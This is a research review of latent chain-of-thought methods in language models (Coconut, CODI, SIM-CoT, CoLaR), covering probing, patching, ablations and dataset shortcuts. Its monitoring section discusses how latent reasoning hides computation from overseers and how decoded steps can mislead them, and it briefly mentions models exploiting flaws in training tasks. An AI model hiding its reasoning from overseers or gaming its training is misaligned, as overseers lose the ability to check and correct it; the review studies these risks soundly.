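In two-hop problems, the intermediate result is readable at all six latent steps, but the last input is not. It goes directly to the answer position, where the model combines it with the intermediate result. Accuracy fell to 3.8% when Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to the latent steps and their start and end markers, so this model does need its latent computation.

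The model doesn't rely equally on all the information that can be read from its latent steps. The researchers gave the model a question with a wrong second input, then patched in hidden states from the correct question. Patching at the start marker after the second layer restored every answer. Patching at the first latent step restored about 80% of answers, and patching at the second restored about 70% in the earlier layers. Patching at later latent steps restored none, although the intermediate result is readable there too.

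Some of the later steps can still be useful. In another test, Liang and Pan let the answer position attend to only one latent step at a time, and any one of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The third and fourth steps therefore contain a usable copy of the result. They probably fail the patching test because the first two steps still contain the wrong value and the model relies on those. The fifth and sixth steps are the clearest case of values that can be read but have no measurable effect in either test.

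With three hops, both intermediate results form in the latent steps. With four or more, only the last one or two are reliably readable, and Liang and Pan find no full chain of intermediate results even when they also examine the input positions. The model seems to compress the early updates. This is possible partly because taking remainders can erase information. Multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30 (mod 50), so after that update the answer no longer depends on which value it was. If the modulus is prime, multiplying by anything except zero keeps different values distinct, so every earlier input still affects the answer. With prime moduli, accuracy drops and the intermediate results become hard or impossible to read.

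Long solutions in GSM8K could fade for a similar reason, because the model skips or merges steps instead of hiding them. But the models differ greatly in size and training, and word problems don't use remainders, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The same patterns in models without feedback

A second difficulty with reading latent steps is that the patterns may be unrelated to the mechanism that researchers credit for them. Aswal and colleagues looked for two well-known patterns in models that lack the supposed mechanism. One is the search pattern that Hao and colleagues described in Coconut. The other is the "scratchpad" pattern that Shen and colleagues described in CODI, where latent steps hold intermediate results for later use.

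For the search pattern, Aswal and colleagues cut latent reasoning short after k steps, started a sentence with "Every", and measured the probability of each category at the corresponding distance from the start. A search should keep several categories in play at first and then settle on the one that leads to the target. The table shows how often the model prefers a correct category to its competitors, as a percentage, on GPT-2:

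| Latent steps before the test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 65.1 | 63.2 | 85.2 | 92.9 |
| Pause-token control | 64.9 | 71.6 | 88.6 | 97.3 |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 90.7 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 70.9 |
| CODI | 64.4 | 51.0 | 66.7 | 78.6 |

The pause-token control reproduces Coconut's pattern without feedback. The probabilities also become more concentrated at about the same rate in both models. Mixed-stage Coconut has the feedback but shows the reverse trend. On Llama, Coconut and the control again look almost the same. The pattern therefore seems to come from the curriculum, which trains both models to continue in writing from where the latent steps left off.

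The early spread across categories also involves very little probability. After one latent step, all the candidate categories together receive less than half a percent of the probability in GPT-2 with Coconut, so what looks like several paths held at once is a division of that small share. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that the category Coconut prefers in the original analysis is typically the model's final answer, which matches the early preference for the target found by entity probing.

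For the scratchpad pattern, Aswal and colleagues measured a hit rate, the share of positions where vocabulary projection produces an intermediate result from the written solution. They took readings at the start of latent reasoning and at each of the six latent steps. The next table sets the average hit rate beside the arithmetic accuracy that each model loses when its latent steps are deleted:

| Model | Hit rate, % | Accuracy lost, points |
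|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pause-token control | 62.1 | 5.0 |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 45.4 | 28.0 |
| GPT-2, mixed-stage Coconut | 42.1 | −8.3 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 41.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama, pause-token control | 58.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama, Coconut | 72.5 | 21.1 |
| Llama, mixed-stage Coconut | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama, CODI | 30.2 | 21.1 |

On GPT-2, the pause-token control has the highest hit rate but loses little accuracy. On Llama, Coconut and CODI lose exactly the same amount of accuracy, although Coconut's hit rate is more than twice CODI's. The hit rate therefore doesn't measure how much a model needs its latent steps. An ordinary Llama with latent positions inserted and no training on the task has a hit rate of 30.7%, as high as CODI's, though some of those hits may be numbers that also occur in the question.

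On GPT-2, CODI's hit rate alternates between 70% to 75% at one position and almost zero at the next, while the control's stays between 59% and 66%. CODI therefore has a lower average, although its results are more readable than the control's at every second position. The alternation disappears on Llama, which suggests that it depends on the base model as well as on CODI's training.

Aswal and colleagues also object that the results aren't in order. The first reading often matches the first written step, but for CODI on GPT-2 the third reading matches the third written step only 15% of the time, and later readings match even less often. This is weaker evidence against a scratchpad, because if CODI uses every second position, the third reading should contain the second result. Many problems also have only two or three steps, so the later readings have nothing to match.

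The control experiments show that a model can produce readable intermediate results without feedback or CODI's distillation, but they don't show that those results go unused. A pause token can compute 3 + 5 without any feedback, and patching showed that the control's extra positions carry information that affects its arithmetic answers. This objection also doesn't affect the value-swapping experiment, in which changing a stored number changed the answer as predicted. That experiment was about what one CODI model does with its latent steps, so its conclusion would stand even if a model with pause tokens did the same.

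### Many possible continuations, but fewer with each step

Cui and colleagues tested the search hypothesis on arithmetic, where latent steps matter more than in ProsQA. They used GPT-2 with their modified version of Coconut, which can continue in writing after a few latent steps. After one to five latent steps, the model wrote the rest 100 times, choosing words at random according to their probabilities. For comparison, a model with a written chain wrote its first few steps normally and sampled the rest.

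A latent step leaves more options open than a written one. After one latent step, the 100 attempts contain about 19 different next steps on average, compared with fewer than 4 after one written step. The average for latent steps rises slightly to 20 after two steps, then falls to 16 after five. The number of different final answers falls from 28 to 16. Cui and colleagues argue that possibilities should keep accumulating with depth in a full breadth-first search. They conclude that the model prunes alternatives before exploring them properly.

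The extra options don't improve the model's choice. After one latent step, at least one of the 100 answers is correct for 82% of problems, compared with 62% for the written chain. But the most common answer is correct for 44% of problems with either method, and after five steps the latent model scores about four points lower than the written chain.

The shrinking numbers are only moderate evidence of pruning. Most of these problems take just a few steps, so there is less left to decide after five latent steps than after one, and even a perfect search would have to narrow by then. Varied output also doesn't prove that a latent step represents several worked-out paths. A vector that leaves the next output uncertain would produce many different continuations too, most of them wrong. The finding is evidence against a search that keeps widening, but it fits both a search with early pruning and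 ordinary uncertainty that fades.

### What this means for monitoring

People who oversee a language model can read its written reasoning for signs of mistakes or bad intent. Latent reasoning removes that text. Vocabulary projection may recover some of it, but the recovered text helps explain the model's answer only if the answer depends on what the latent steps contain. In most ProsQA models it doesn't, so even a perfectly readable latent step would reveal little about how the model solved the puzzle.

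Dilgren and Wiegreffe think latent reasoning is less opaque than people feared, because on arithmetic, simple tools recover a sensible solution for most correct answers from most of their models. They also point out that written reasoning has helped researchers catch models exploiting flaws in their training tasks, even though it doesn't always reflect what a model does internally. Decoded latent steps might be useful despite the same limitation. Forward chaining fails much more often on wrong answers, so its failure could also be a warning that an answer is unreliable.

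Latent steps can provide a warning sign of mistakes even if the answer doesn't depend on them, as long as the sign also goes along with mistakes on new problems. Using the steps to explain an answer does require that dependence. The decoded steps in Bailey's problem suggest that the model added 40 when it should have subtracted it, but to confirm this we would have to change the 40 in the latent steps and check whether the 140 changes too.

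Aswal and colleagues are more cautious and warn of "false interpretability", in which latent states contain readable information that looks like an explanation but does not affect what the model does. An overseer who trusts this information could be worse off than one who knows that the reasoning is hidden, because the harmful computation may happen elsewhere. They recommend first finding out which parts of the latent steps influence the answer, for instance with the gradient directions, and then trying to interpret only those parts.

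The optimistic view has some causal support for arithmetic in small CODI models, where swapping a stored value can change the answer as predicted. However, this support comes only from short problems, and the swap often fails even there. These models also learned their latent steps alongside written equations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that this training may be why the steps are readable, and that vocabulary projection could fail on a model that learned latent reasoning with less guidance from text, for example during its initial training.

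## Whether the gains come from training or from latent steps at test time

In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's experiments, GPT-2 solves 98.0% of ProsQA puzzles after Coconut training and 76.0% after training to answer directly. The Coconut model gives the same answers without its latent steps, so the 22-point gain could come from the difference in training.

### What the usual comparison leaves uncontrolled

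A direct-answer model trains only on questions and answers, while Coconut and CODI also train on worked solutions. For the Rex puzzle, their training data would include both the answer, that Rex is a blicket, and the sentences that lead there through dax and wug. These sentences may teach the network to follow a chain of rules, which it could then do without writing anything or running any latent steps.

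Some latent reasoning models also train for more epochs (passes over the data). On ProsQA, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 for 50 epochs with Coconut and 40 with CODI, but only 25 with written reasoning or direct answers. The extra epochs can't explain all of the gains, because on Llama, Coconut scored 97.6% and the direct-answer model scored 87.8% after 10 epochs each.

### One model with three ways to answer

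For a fairer comparison, the researchers who swapped stored values in CODI's latent steps also trained a single Llama model to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe extended this comparison to 12 models, covering two methods (Coconut and CODI), two base models (GPT-2 and Llama), and three datasets.

Two special markers select the mode. In direct mode, the marker that ends reasoning comes straight after the question. In written mode, a marker that begins reasoning comes after the question, and the model writes its steps and then the end marker. In latent mode, the six latent steps run between the two markers. The training loss gives the three modes equal weight:

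L = L_latent + L_written + L_direct

CODI adds its distillation term to this sum. Since all three modes use the same weights, a difference in accuracy between them can only come from what happens at test time. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Mode | GSM8K | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | Direct | 22.4 | 100.0 | 94.2 |
| | Written | 41.3 | 100.0 | 88.2 |
| | Latent | 22.1 | 100.0 | 94.2 |
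| Llama, Coconut | Direct | 29.2 | 94.9 | 99.8 |
| | Written | 59.4 | 94.6 | 98.4 |
| | Latent | 30.1 | 94.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-2, CODI | Direct | 27.8 | 94.5 | 79.8 |
| | Written | 37.2 | 94.4 | 72.6 |
| | Latent | 33.7 | 94.8 | 80.0 |
| Llama, CODI | Direct | 36.1 | 93.4 | 96.8 |
| | Written | 53.6 | 99.6 | 94.8 |
| | Latent | 33.7 | 93.4 | 96.4 |

On the logic puzzles, accuracy in direct and latent mode differs by at most 0.4 points, which on ProsQA is two puzzles out of 500. Coconut scores the same in both modes. In direct mode, GPT-2 trained with Coconut solves 94.2% of ProsQA, 18 points more than GPT-2 trained only on direct answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that latent reasoning models probably do better on these tasks because of their training, not because of extra computation at test time.

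Coconut's lead over written reasoning on ProsQA also shrinks, from 24 points with separately trained GPT-2 models to 6 in the three-mode model. Written mode is still the weakest of the three on ProsQA for all four models, perhaps because writing out the route creates more chances for error. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-2 with a written chain often produces rules that aren't in the puzzle or follows a valid route to the wrong category.

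### Small gains on arithmetic

On GSM8K, Coconut's latent mode does about as well as its direct mode, scoring 0.3 points lower on GPT-2 and 0.9 higher on Llama. CODI's latent mode scores 5.9 points higher than its direct mode on GPT-2 and 2.4 lower on Llama. The Llama difference is about 32 of the 1,319 test problems, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

In the original three-mode experiment, also with CODI on Llama, the gain was 4.9 points, from 36.7% to 41.6%. Both results are far from the 24.7 points that separate CODI from a direct-answer Llama in Shen and colleagues' paper. The direct modes in the two experiments score almost the same, so the disagreement is in the latent mode's scores. One difference is that the original model was also trained on CommonsenseQA.

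The benefit of latent steps also varied between test sets in the original experiment. On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems, latent steps raised accuracy from 67.8% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.4% for written reasoning. They added 2.7 points on SVAMP, a third arithmetic set, and nothing on CommonsenseQA. Latent steps can therefore improve a model's arithmetic even when its direct mode has had the same training.

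The small gains on GSM8K don't necessarily contradict the early-stopping results, where GPT-2 with Coconut needed about four of its six latent steps on average. The two sets of results came from separately trained models, and both findings could be true even within one three-mode model. In latent mode, the model may have learned to take the 28 in Walt's problem from a latent step when it reaches the answer position, so removing that step makes the answer wrong. In direct mode, the model has learned to answer without latent steps and may work out the total in its layers while it processes the question. The latent steps would then be necessary in latent mode without making it more accurate than direct mode.

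Two modes with nearly the same accuracy may also solve different problems. GPT-2 with Coconut gets 22.4% right in one mode and 22.1% in the other, but these totals don't show how many problems it solves in both.

### How joint training changes both modes

Training one model in three modes doesn't just measure its abilities. It also changes them, as a comparison with the separately trained models on GSM8K makes clear:

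| Model | Direct, separate | Direct, three-mode | Latent, separate | Latent, three-mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 16.8 | 22.4 | 33.1 | 22.1 |
| Llama, Coconut | 30.1 | 29.2 | 35.7 | 30.1 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 16.8 | 27.8 | 42.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama, CODI | 30.1 | 36.1 | 56.0 | 33.7 |

The direct mode usually improves, but the latent mode gets worse in every case. For CODI on Llama, the direct mode gains 6 points while the latent mode loses 22. CODI on GPT-2 is the only case where the direct mode's improvement narrows the gap more than the latent mode's decline does.

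Dilgren and Wiegreffe's method of selecting checkpoints may have contributed. For each model, they kept the saved version with the highest harmonic mean of the three accuracies, an average that a single low score pulls down sharply. A checkpoint with excellent latent reasoning but poor direct answers would therefore score badly. Another possibility is that a network that has to learn to answer directly anyway uses much the same computation in latent mode.

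Whatever the cause, the three-mode result can't show that latent steps add nothing to an ordinary CODI model's arithmetic. The best direct mode on Llama scores 36.1%, 20 points below separately trained CODI, and the gap on GPT-2 is 14 points. A better direct baseline lowers the estimate of what the latent steps contribute, which is about 25 points on both base models when CODI is compared with an ordinary direct-answer model.

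Across all three datasets, the direct mode beats a separately trained direct-answer model in 9 of 12 cases. The exceptions are all on Llama: Coconut on GSM8K, and both methods on PrOntoQA, where the separately trained model already scores 99.8%. So training a model to reason also tends to improve its direct answers, but training on worked solutions may not be enough. CODI also trains GPT-2 on them, yet its direct mode reaches only 79.8% on ProsQA, compared with 94.2% after Coconut, which gradually replaces written steps with latent ones.

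### What feeding the vector back adds

Hao and colleagues had already separated the curriculum from the latent steps in their original experiments. One variant goes through every stage of Coconut's curriculum, but the written steps are removed and nothing replaces them. Together with their other GPT-2 variants, it lets us compare models that differ in what comes between the question and the answer, with and without the curriculum. The models without the curriculum are not trained on written reasoning.

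| Between question and answer | ProsQA, no curriculum | ProsQA, curriculum | GSM8K, no curriculum | GSM8K, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7 | 95.5 | 16.5 | 21.6 |
| Pause tokens | 75.9 | 96.6 | 16.4 | 24.1 |
| Latent steps | 76.1 | 97.0 | 14.4 | 34.1 |

On ProsQA, the curriculum adds 19 to 21 points in every row, and latent steps add only 1.5 points on top of it. On arithmetic, most of the gain comes from combining the two. Latent steps alone don't help and the curriculum alone adds 5 points, but together they add almost 18.

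A more gradual curriculum might reduce the role of latent steps even on arithmetic. Hao and colleagues also list results for iCoT, an older method that removes written reasoning token by token and has no latent steps. It scores 98.2% on ProsQA and 30.0% on GSM8K, where it is 4 points below Coconut. The researchers suggest that iCoT's finer schedule and a few other tricks make training easier. Some of Coconut's 12.5-point lead over a model trained on the same curriculum without latent steps may therefore reflect how well each model trained.

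The pause-token control is the closest test of the feedback itself. In Aswal and colleagues' GPT-2 versions, the control scores 95.4% on ProsQA and Coconut scores 98.0%, a difference of 13 puzzles, and the confidence intervals overlap. On arithmetic, the control scores 26.4% and Coconut scores 35.7%, and the intervals are far apart. On Llama, the control scores 0.2 points higher than Coconut on ProsQA and 6.4 points lower on arithmetic.

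Feeding the vector back thus seems to add 6 to 10 points on arithmetic and little or nothing on ProsQA. This makes sense if the benefit comes from sequential depth, which pause tokens lack, since each result in a problem like Walt's depends on the one before. The Llama comparison is less convincing because the control scores below an ordinary direct-answer Llama, which Coconut beats by only about 3 points.

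Adding latent steps doesn't always improve accuracy, as might be expected if depth is what helps. Hao and colleagues found that arithmetic accuracy rose steadily as they went from zero to one to two latent steps for each written step. But in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), accuracy stays between 31.3% and 33.5% for Coconut models with 6 to 21 latent steps in total. The speed advantage also falls from 3.1 times to 1.4 times in the longest version. Most grade-school problems take only a few steps, so six latent steps may already provide all the depth they need, and the result doesn't imply that the first six are useless.

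### What the training teaches on ProsQA

A higher score on ProsQA doesn't prove that the curriculum taught the model to follow the rules. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, edited 405 test puzzles so that the correct answer changed to the other option. In the Rex puzzle, such an edit could turn "every wug is a blicket" into "every wug is a gorple". A search program confirmed that the old answer was now unreachable and the new one reachable. They then measured counterfactual responsiveness, or CFR:

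CFR = P(new answer on the edited puzzle, given a correct answer on the original)

A model that follows the rules should switch to the new answer, because any valid method would lead to it, including working backwards from the wrong option. GPT-2 with a written chain switches 72.5% of the time, compared with 16.6% for Coconut, 3.8% for CODI, and 0.3% for a direct-answer model. Random guessing between the two options would give about 50%, so the models that answer without writing must be relying largely on something in the puzzle that the edit leaves in place. This is consistent with a dataset shortcut.

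In Coconut, this reliance grows as accuracy improves. During the stages with two and three latent steps, accuracy on the original puzzles rises from 72.8% to 90.6%, while CFR falls from 69.5% to 28.3%. Accuracy on the edited puzzles falls from 60.7% to 27.9%, so the model increasingly gives the old answer rather than just becoming less certain. Jin and colleagues also tested whether editing itself lowers accuracy. Late in training, the model is right on 96.8% of puzzles after edits that preserve the answer, but on only 20.9% of the same puzzles after edits that change it.

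Much of GPT-2's gain from Coconut's curriculum on ProsQA may therefore come from learning a better way to pick the right option in puzzles from this particular generator. That would explain why the gain remains without latent steps, and it makes the high scores in direct mode weak evidence of reasoning inside the network. Llama shows the same pattern, with CFR falling by 42.3 points over the same two stages while accuracy rises.

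## What makes a model depend on its latent steps

Most Coconut and CODI models solve logic puzzles just as well without their latent steps, but some latent reasoning models fail badly without them. The two groups differ in pretraining, network shape, training objective and task, often in several at once, so working out which difference matters takes some care.

### Networks trained from scratch

The small networks that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA do rely on their latent steps. This is their accuracy when the hidden vectors are 768 numbers long:

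| Layers | With latent steps | Without | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5 | 13.8 | 80.7 |
| 4 | 96.2 | 16.0 | 80.2 |
| 8 | 95.2 | 53.0 | 42.2 |
| 12 | 91.2 | 34.1 | 57.1 |

The 12-layer network has the same depth and width as the pretrained GPT-2. GPT-2 loses no accuracy when its latent steps are removed, but the 12-layer network, which was not pretrained, loses 57 points. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues infer that network size can't fully explain why fine-tuned models bypass their latent steps, and that something in pretraining or fine-tuning may push them to do so.

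Besides lacking pretraining, these networks have simpler puzzles and a different training objective. On the Rex puzzle, they would learn to name "dax" after one latent step, "wug" after two and "blicket" after three, but would never practise naming "blicket" straight after the question. In ordinary Coconut, the training text includes the final answer at every stage, so the model can start learning to answer directly from the question at the start of training. The large drops in the table may be due as much to this difference in objective as to the random starting weights.

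### Do pretrained networks commit to one word too early?

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest why pretraining might matter. Next-token training rewards a network for making one word much more probable than the rest by the top layer. Coconut feeds the top layer's output back as the next input. If that vector mostly represents "wug", it carries little information about alternatives such as "zug", so a latent step has little advantage over a written word.

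They tested this on Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters and saved checkpoints from its pretraining. They picked k tokens at random and averaged their embeddings with equal weights:

ẽ = (1/k)(e_1 + … + e_k)

They fed this mixture to the network, applied vocabulary projection at each layer, and computed the entropy of the resulting probabilities:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. It drops sharply in the last layers of the trained network, however many tokens are in the mixture, but stays near its maximum in a copy with random weights. The drop develops gradually across pretraining checkpoints. Fine-tuning GPT-2 with Coconut doesn't undo it, since the model's latent steps then have almost no entropy at any layer. But in a two-layer network trained from scratch, latent steps keep more entropy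 than written steps do.

The comparison with random weights is weaker than it looks because an untrained network spreads its probability over nearly the whole vocabulary for any input. Its high entropy therefore doesn't mean that it has preserved the mixture. A network that preserved k equally weighted tokens and nothing else would have an entropy of log k, which is far below the maximum when k is small.

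Early commitment to one word is a reasonable explanation for why fine-tuned models don't search several paths at once, but it doesn't explain why they can skip their latent steps altogether. A model that writes out its reasoning also commits to one word at a time, yet it depends heavily on those steps. A latent step that represented only "wug" could be just as necessary. GPT-2, with the same pretraining, also depends on its latent steps for arithmetic. Even the lost search may not be due to next-token training alone. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues infer this from networks that learn written reasoning from scratch before latent reasoning, which still give weight to several neighbours at once.

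### Width and depth

To separate width from depth, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues held the size of the network at about 15 million parameters and made it narrower as they added layers. They also repeated the experiment at a constant width of 768. Each accuracy below is an average over three training runs:

| Layers | Width at matched size | With latent steps | Without | Width 768, with | Width 768, without |
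|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 | 30.9 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 | 96.9 | 33.2 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 | 83.4 | 67.9 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 54.4 |

At matched size, the benefit of latent steps shrinks from 65 points with two layers to 2 points with twelve. Over this range, most of the lost accuracy seems to come from the added layers. In the constant-width results, the 12-layer network does no better at width 768 than at 320, and the 8-layer network gains less than two points from twice the width. These results don't fit Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' interpretation that width matters far more than depth.

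The repeats also cast doubt on the single runs in the earlier table, where the 12-layer network scored 91.2% with its latent steps. The three repeats average 71.7% with a standard deviation of 8.8, so none of them can have scored that high.

Width does matter in narrower networks. With four layers, increasing the width from 256 to 384 raises accuracy from 66.6% to 90.5%, and the drop in accuracy from deleting the latent steps grows from 6 points to 58. At widths of 64 and below, deletion never lowers accuracy by more than 3 points, and even networks with twelve layers don't exceed 68.3% accuracy. This makes sense if a latent vector has to represent many categories at once. In theory, the required width is at least on the order of the number of categories in a puzzle, about 28 here, but the trained networks needed roughly ten times that.

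The narrow or very deep networks that score 65% to 70% with or without latent steps don't need them because they have mostly failed to learn latent reasoning and rely on what they can work out directly from the question. The fine-tuned GPT-2 gets 99% from the question alone, so latent steps have almost nothing to add. No configuration trained from scratch averages more than 73.2% without latent steps. Extra layers probably help a network solve puzzles directly, since accuracy without latent steps more than doubles between two layers and eight. But having GPT-2's shape isn't enough for a network trained from scratch to learn GPT-2's direct solution.

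### Keeping the answer out of early training

Coconut models trained on ProsQA use their latent steps a little early in training and then stop. Jin and colleagues overwrote all the latent steps with random noise of the same length as the original vectors, at checkpoints throughout training. In GPT-2, the noise changed 13.9% of answers just after the first latent step replaced a written one, and none by the end of training. Two more training runs showed the same decline as far as they went, with the noise changing 2% to 4% of answers by the middle of the curriculum.

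Cui and colleagues tried to prevent this with two changes to Coconut's training. The first mixes in examples from earlier stages, so that at stage k the share of examples from stage i is proportional to i + 1. At stage 3, 10% of the examples have no latent steps, 20% have one, 30% two and 40% three. The second change trains the model to predict only the next written step during the early stages. After one latent step on the Rex puzzle, the model would train on "Every dax is a wug" but not on the rest of the reasoning or the answer. The aim is to keep the model from seeing question and answer together so often that it learns to map one directly to the other.

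These are the ProsQA results for GPT-2, with and without the very strong noise that the same researchers used in their other tests:

| Training | Clean | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Coconut | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Reuse of earlier stages | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| Next step only | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Both changes | 93.6 | 4.4 |

Neither change has much effect alone, but together they make a pretrained GPT-2 depend almost completely on undamaged latent steps, while lowering its accuracy by about four points. This is the best evidence that pretraining doesn't make a model inevitably bypass those steps. It also supports the suspicion about the networks trained from scratch, whose objective also makes the answer unavailable until the latent steps have reached it.

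It is less clear why both changes are needed. The later stages, where the answer is the only target, may overwrite the step-by-step reasoning unless earlier examples preserve it. The 4.4% also needs caution, because a model that had lost its reasoning and guessed between the two options would score 50%. The noise must often leave this model unable to name either option, perhaps because it continues the reasoning when it should answer. Replacing the latent steps with averages or with steps from another puzzle would be a better, less disruptive test.

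### Tying latent steps to written steps

Another approach gives each latent step its own target. Cui and colleagues compared two such methods from 2025, SIM-CoT and CoLaR, with Coconut and CODI.

SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a language model that has to reconstruct the k-th written step y_k from the k-th latent step z_k and nothing else. Its extra loss is the usual one for predicting text:

L_step = −Σ log p(y_k | z_k)

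For Walt's problem, the decoder should recover "4 × 6 = 24" from the first latent step. According to *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026), the decoder was originally meant to stop latent steps from becoming nearly identical when a model runs many of them. Cui and colleagues applied it on top of CODI.

CoLaR compresses the written reasoning by averaging the vectors of each group of c consecutive tokens and using the average as the target for one latent step. With c set to 5, as in these experiments, a written solution of 30 tokens becomes six latent targets.

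Deleting the latent steps reduces CoLaR to almost zero on GSM8K and to about 50%, the rate for guessing, on ProsQA. SIM-CoT loses accuracy on GSM8K but hardly any on ProsQA. The strong noise gives a similar picture:

| Model | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, noise | ProsQA, clean | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SIM-CoT | 42.2 | 7.1 | 80.6 | 75.6 |
| GPT-2, CoLaR | 18.4 | 2.8 | 77.5 | 46.8 |
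| Llama, SIM-CoT | 56.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama, CoLaR | 25.2 | 3.3 | 98.2 | 60.9 |

On Llama, SIM-CoT and CODI have almost the same arithmetic accuracy without noise, but noise lowers SIM-CoT's accuracy to 10.1% and CODI's only to 27.5%. SIM-CoT's added supervision therefore seems to make the model depend more on its latent steps in arithmetic. On ProsQA, the supervision makes little difference. A loss that makes a latent step decodable doesn't directly affect whether the answer position uses that step, and on ProsQA answering evidently doesn't require it.

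CoLaR depends on its latent steps, but in most of these tests it is little or no more accurate than a model trained to answer directly. With Llama, it scores 25.2% on GSM8K, below the 30.1% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe got from a Llama trained to answer immediately. With GPT-2, it is within two points of the direct-answer model on both tasks. The only clear gain is with Llama on ProsQA, where CoLaR scores 98.2% and the direct-answer model scores 87.8%. A lower compression factor might improve CoLaR's accuracy on arithmetic.

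Cui and colleagues describe a trade-off in which stronger supervision reduces shortcuts but leaves less room for alternatives in the latent steps. To measure this, they sampled 100 answers to each arithmetic problem and counted the different ones. GPT-2 gave an average of 15.8 different answers with their modified Coconut, 13.0 with CODI, 13.6 with SIM-CoT and 3.2 with CoLaR. These results suggest a trade-off only because of CoLaR, since SIM-CoT has stronger supervision than CODI and slightly more variety. On Llama the averages, in the same order, are 10.0, 6.4, 7.5 and 7.6, so CODI has the least variety. Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI has less variety than expected because it relies more on shortcuts. If so, the count doesn't measure the effect of supervision alone.

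Jin and colleagues tested a simpler form of step supervision within Coconut. The hidden state h_j that replaces written step j has to predict c_j, the first token of the category that the step reaches. If T is the set of written tokens that remain and m is the number of replaced steps, the loss is

L = −(1 / (|T| + m)) [Σ log p(x_t | earlier tokens) + Σ log p(c_j | h_j)]

where the first sum runs over the tokens in T and the second over the m replaced steps. In the Rex puzzle, the first latent vector would have to predict the beginning of "dax". They then ran their test with edited puzzles, in which changing one rule makes the other option correct. With six latent steps, the supervised GPT-2 switches to the new answer on 29.6% of the puzzles it originally solved, up from 10.1% for a Coconut model on the same shortened schedule. Accuracy on the original puzzles rises too, from 89.6% to 95.6%.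 A written chain still switches far more often, 72.5% of the time.

Reusing earlier stages, by contrast, has no effect on this measure when all the reasoning is latent. When the model runs only two latent steps and writes out the rest, reusing them raises the rate from 10.1% to 53.2%. The model can still follow the rules, but it does so when it writes out its reasoning.

### Why arithmetic creates more dependence

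The tasks differ most plainly in how well a model does without any reasoning steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 to answer directly and got 87.9% on PrOntoQA, 76.0% on ProsQA and 16.8% on GSM8K, so latent steps have far more errors to correct on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. This probably affects training as well. Once a model can give the right answer a high probability without using its latent steps, the loss is small and training does little to make those steps contribute. This explanation is a conjecture, though it fits Coconut's gradual loss of dependence on its latent steps on ProsQA.

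The form of the answer also matters. Jin and colleagues tested this by training Coconut on the same GSM8K problems in two versions, one with an open numerical answer and one with a choice between the right number and a wrong one. In the open version, the share of answers changed by noise in the latent steps rose from 64.1% early in training to 87.4% at the end. In the two-option version, it fell from 31.6% to 10.1%. So the effect of noise can decline during training on arithmetic problems, as it does on ProsQA, if the model only has to choose between two answers.

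The measure accounts for part of the gap, because an open answer can change in many ways and a choice between two options can change in only one. But if the choices had depended entirely on the latent steps, about half of them should have changed when the researchers replaced those steps with ones from another question. Only 11.3% did, compared with 93.2% of the open answers. Jin and colleagues don't attribute the result to the answer format alone, because the two models were trained separately from different starting checkpoints, and the wrong options could contain cues of their own.

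The accuracies suggest that something like this happens. With open answers, Coconut solves 35.6% of the validation problems. If it solved the same share of the two-option problems and guessed the rest, it would get about 68%, but it gets 86.8%. The model might find it easier to recognise a right answer than to produce one, or it might reject wrong options for superficial reasons. Some of the wrong options are intermediate results, and others are the right number plus or minus 1 or 10, doubled, or halved. For example, a model could perhaps rule out 28 as the number of miles Walt walks on Wednesday without working out that the right answer is 13.

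A third possible reason is that some problems need intermediate results that aren't in the question. Every category between Rex and blicket is already in the question, and the network can link one to the next by attention as it reads. Walt's 28 isn't in the question, so some position has to compute it and make it available to later ones. The same is true of the running value in Liang and Pan's task, where the model did little better than guessing once the answer position couldn't attend to the latent steps. But that network has only three layers, so the result may be due as much to its depth as to the task.

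These reasons don't make dependence inevitable for arithmetic or impossible for logic puzzles. The older iCoT method reaches 30.0% on GSM8K with no latent steps, and changing the training can make GPT-2 depend on its latent steps on ProsQA. Testing models on an open-answer version of ProsQA, or on arithmetic problems with the same direct-answer accuracy as ProsQA, would help distinguish between the reasons.

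### Closing the direct route

A more drastic remedy is to block the answer tokens from attending to the question. *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) does this in a model that reasons about images, using an attention mask that tightens during training. At first the answer tokens can attend to the image and the question. As the mask tightens, they must rely more on the latent steps, until these are their only source of information about the problem. This design makes the answer depend on the latent steps, at least under the training conditions.

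*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) changes the training data but leaves open the route around the latent steps. It argues that image models ignore latent steps because the steps don't make the training examples much easier. When the examples are designed so that the latent steps do help, a model learns to rely on them when it answers. The paper thus uses an intervention to test an idea close to the conjecture about arithmetic, though on a different kind of model.

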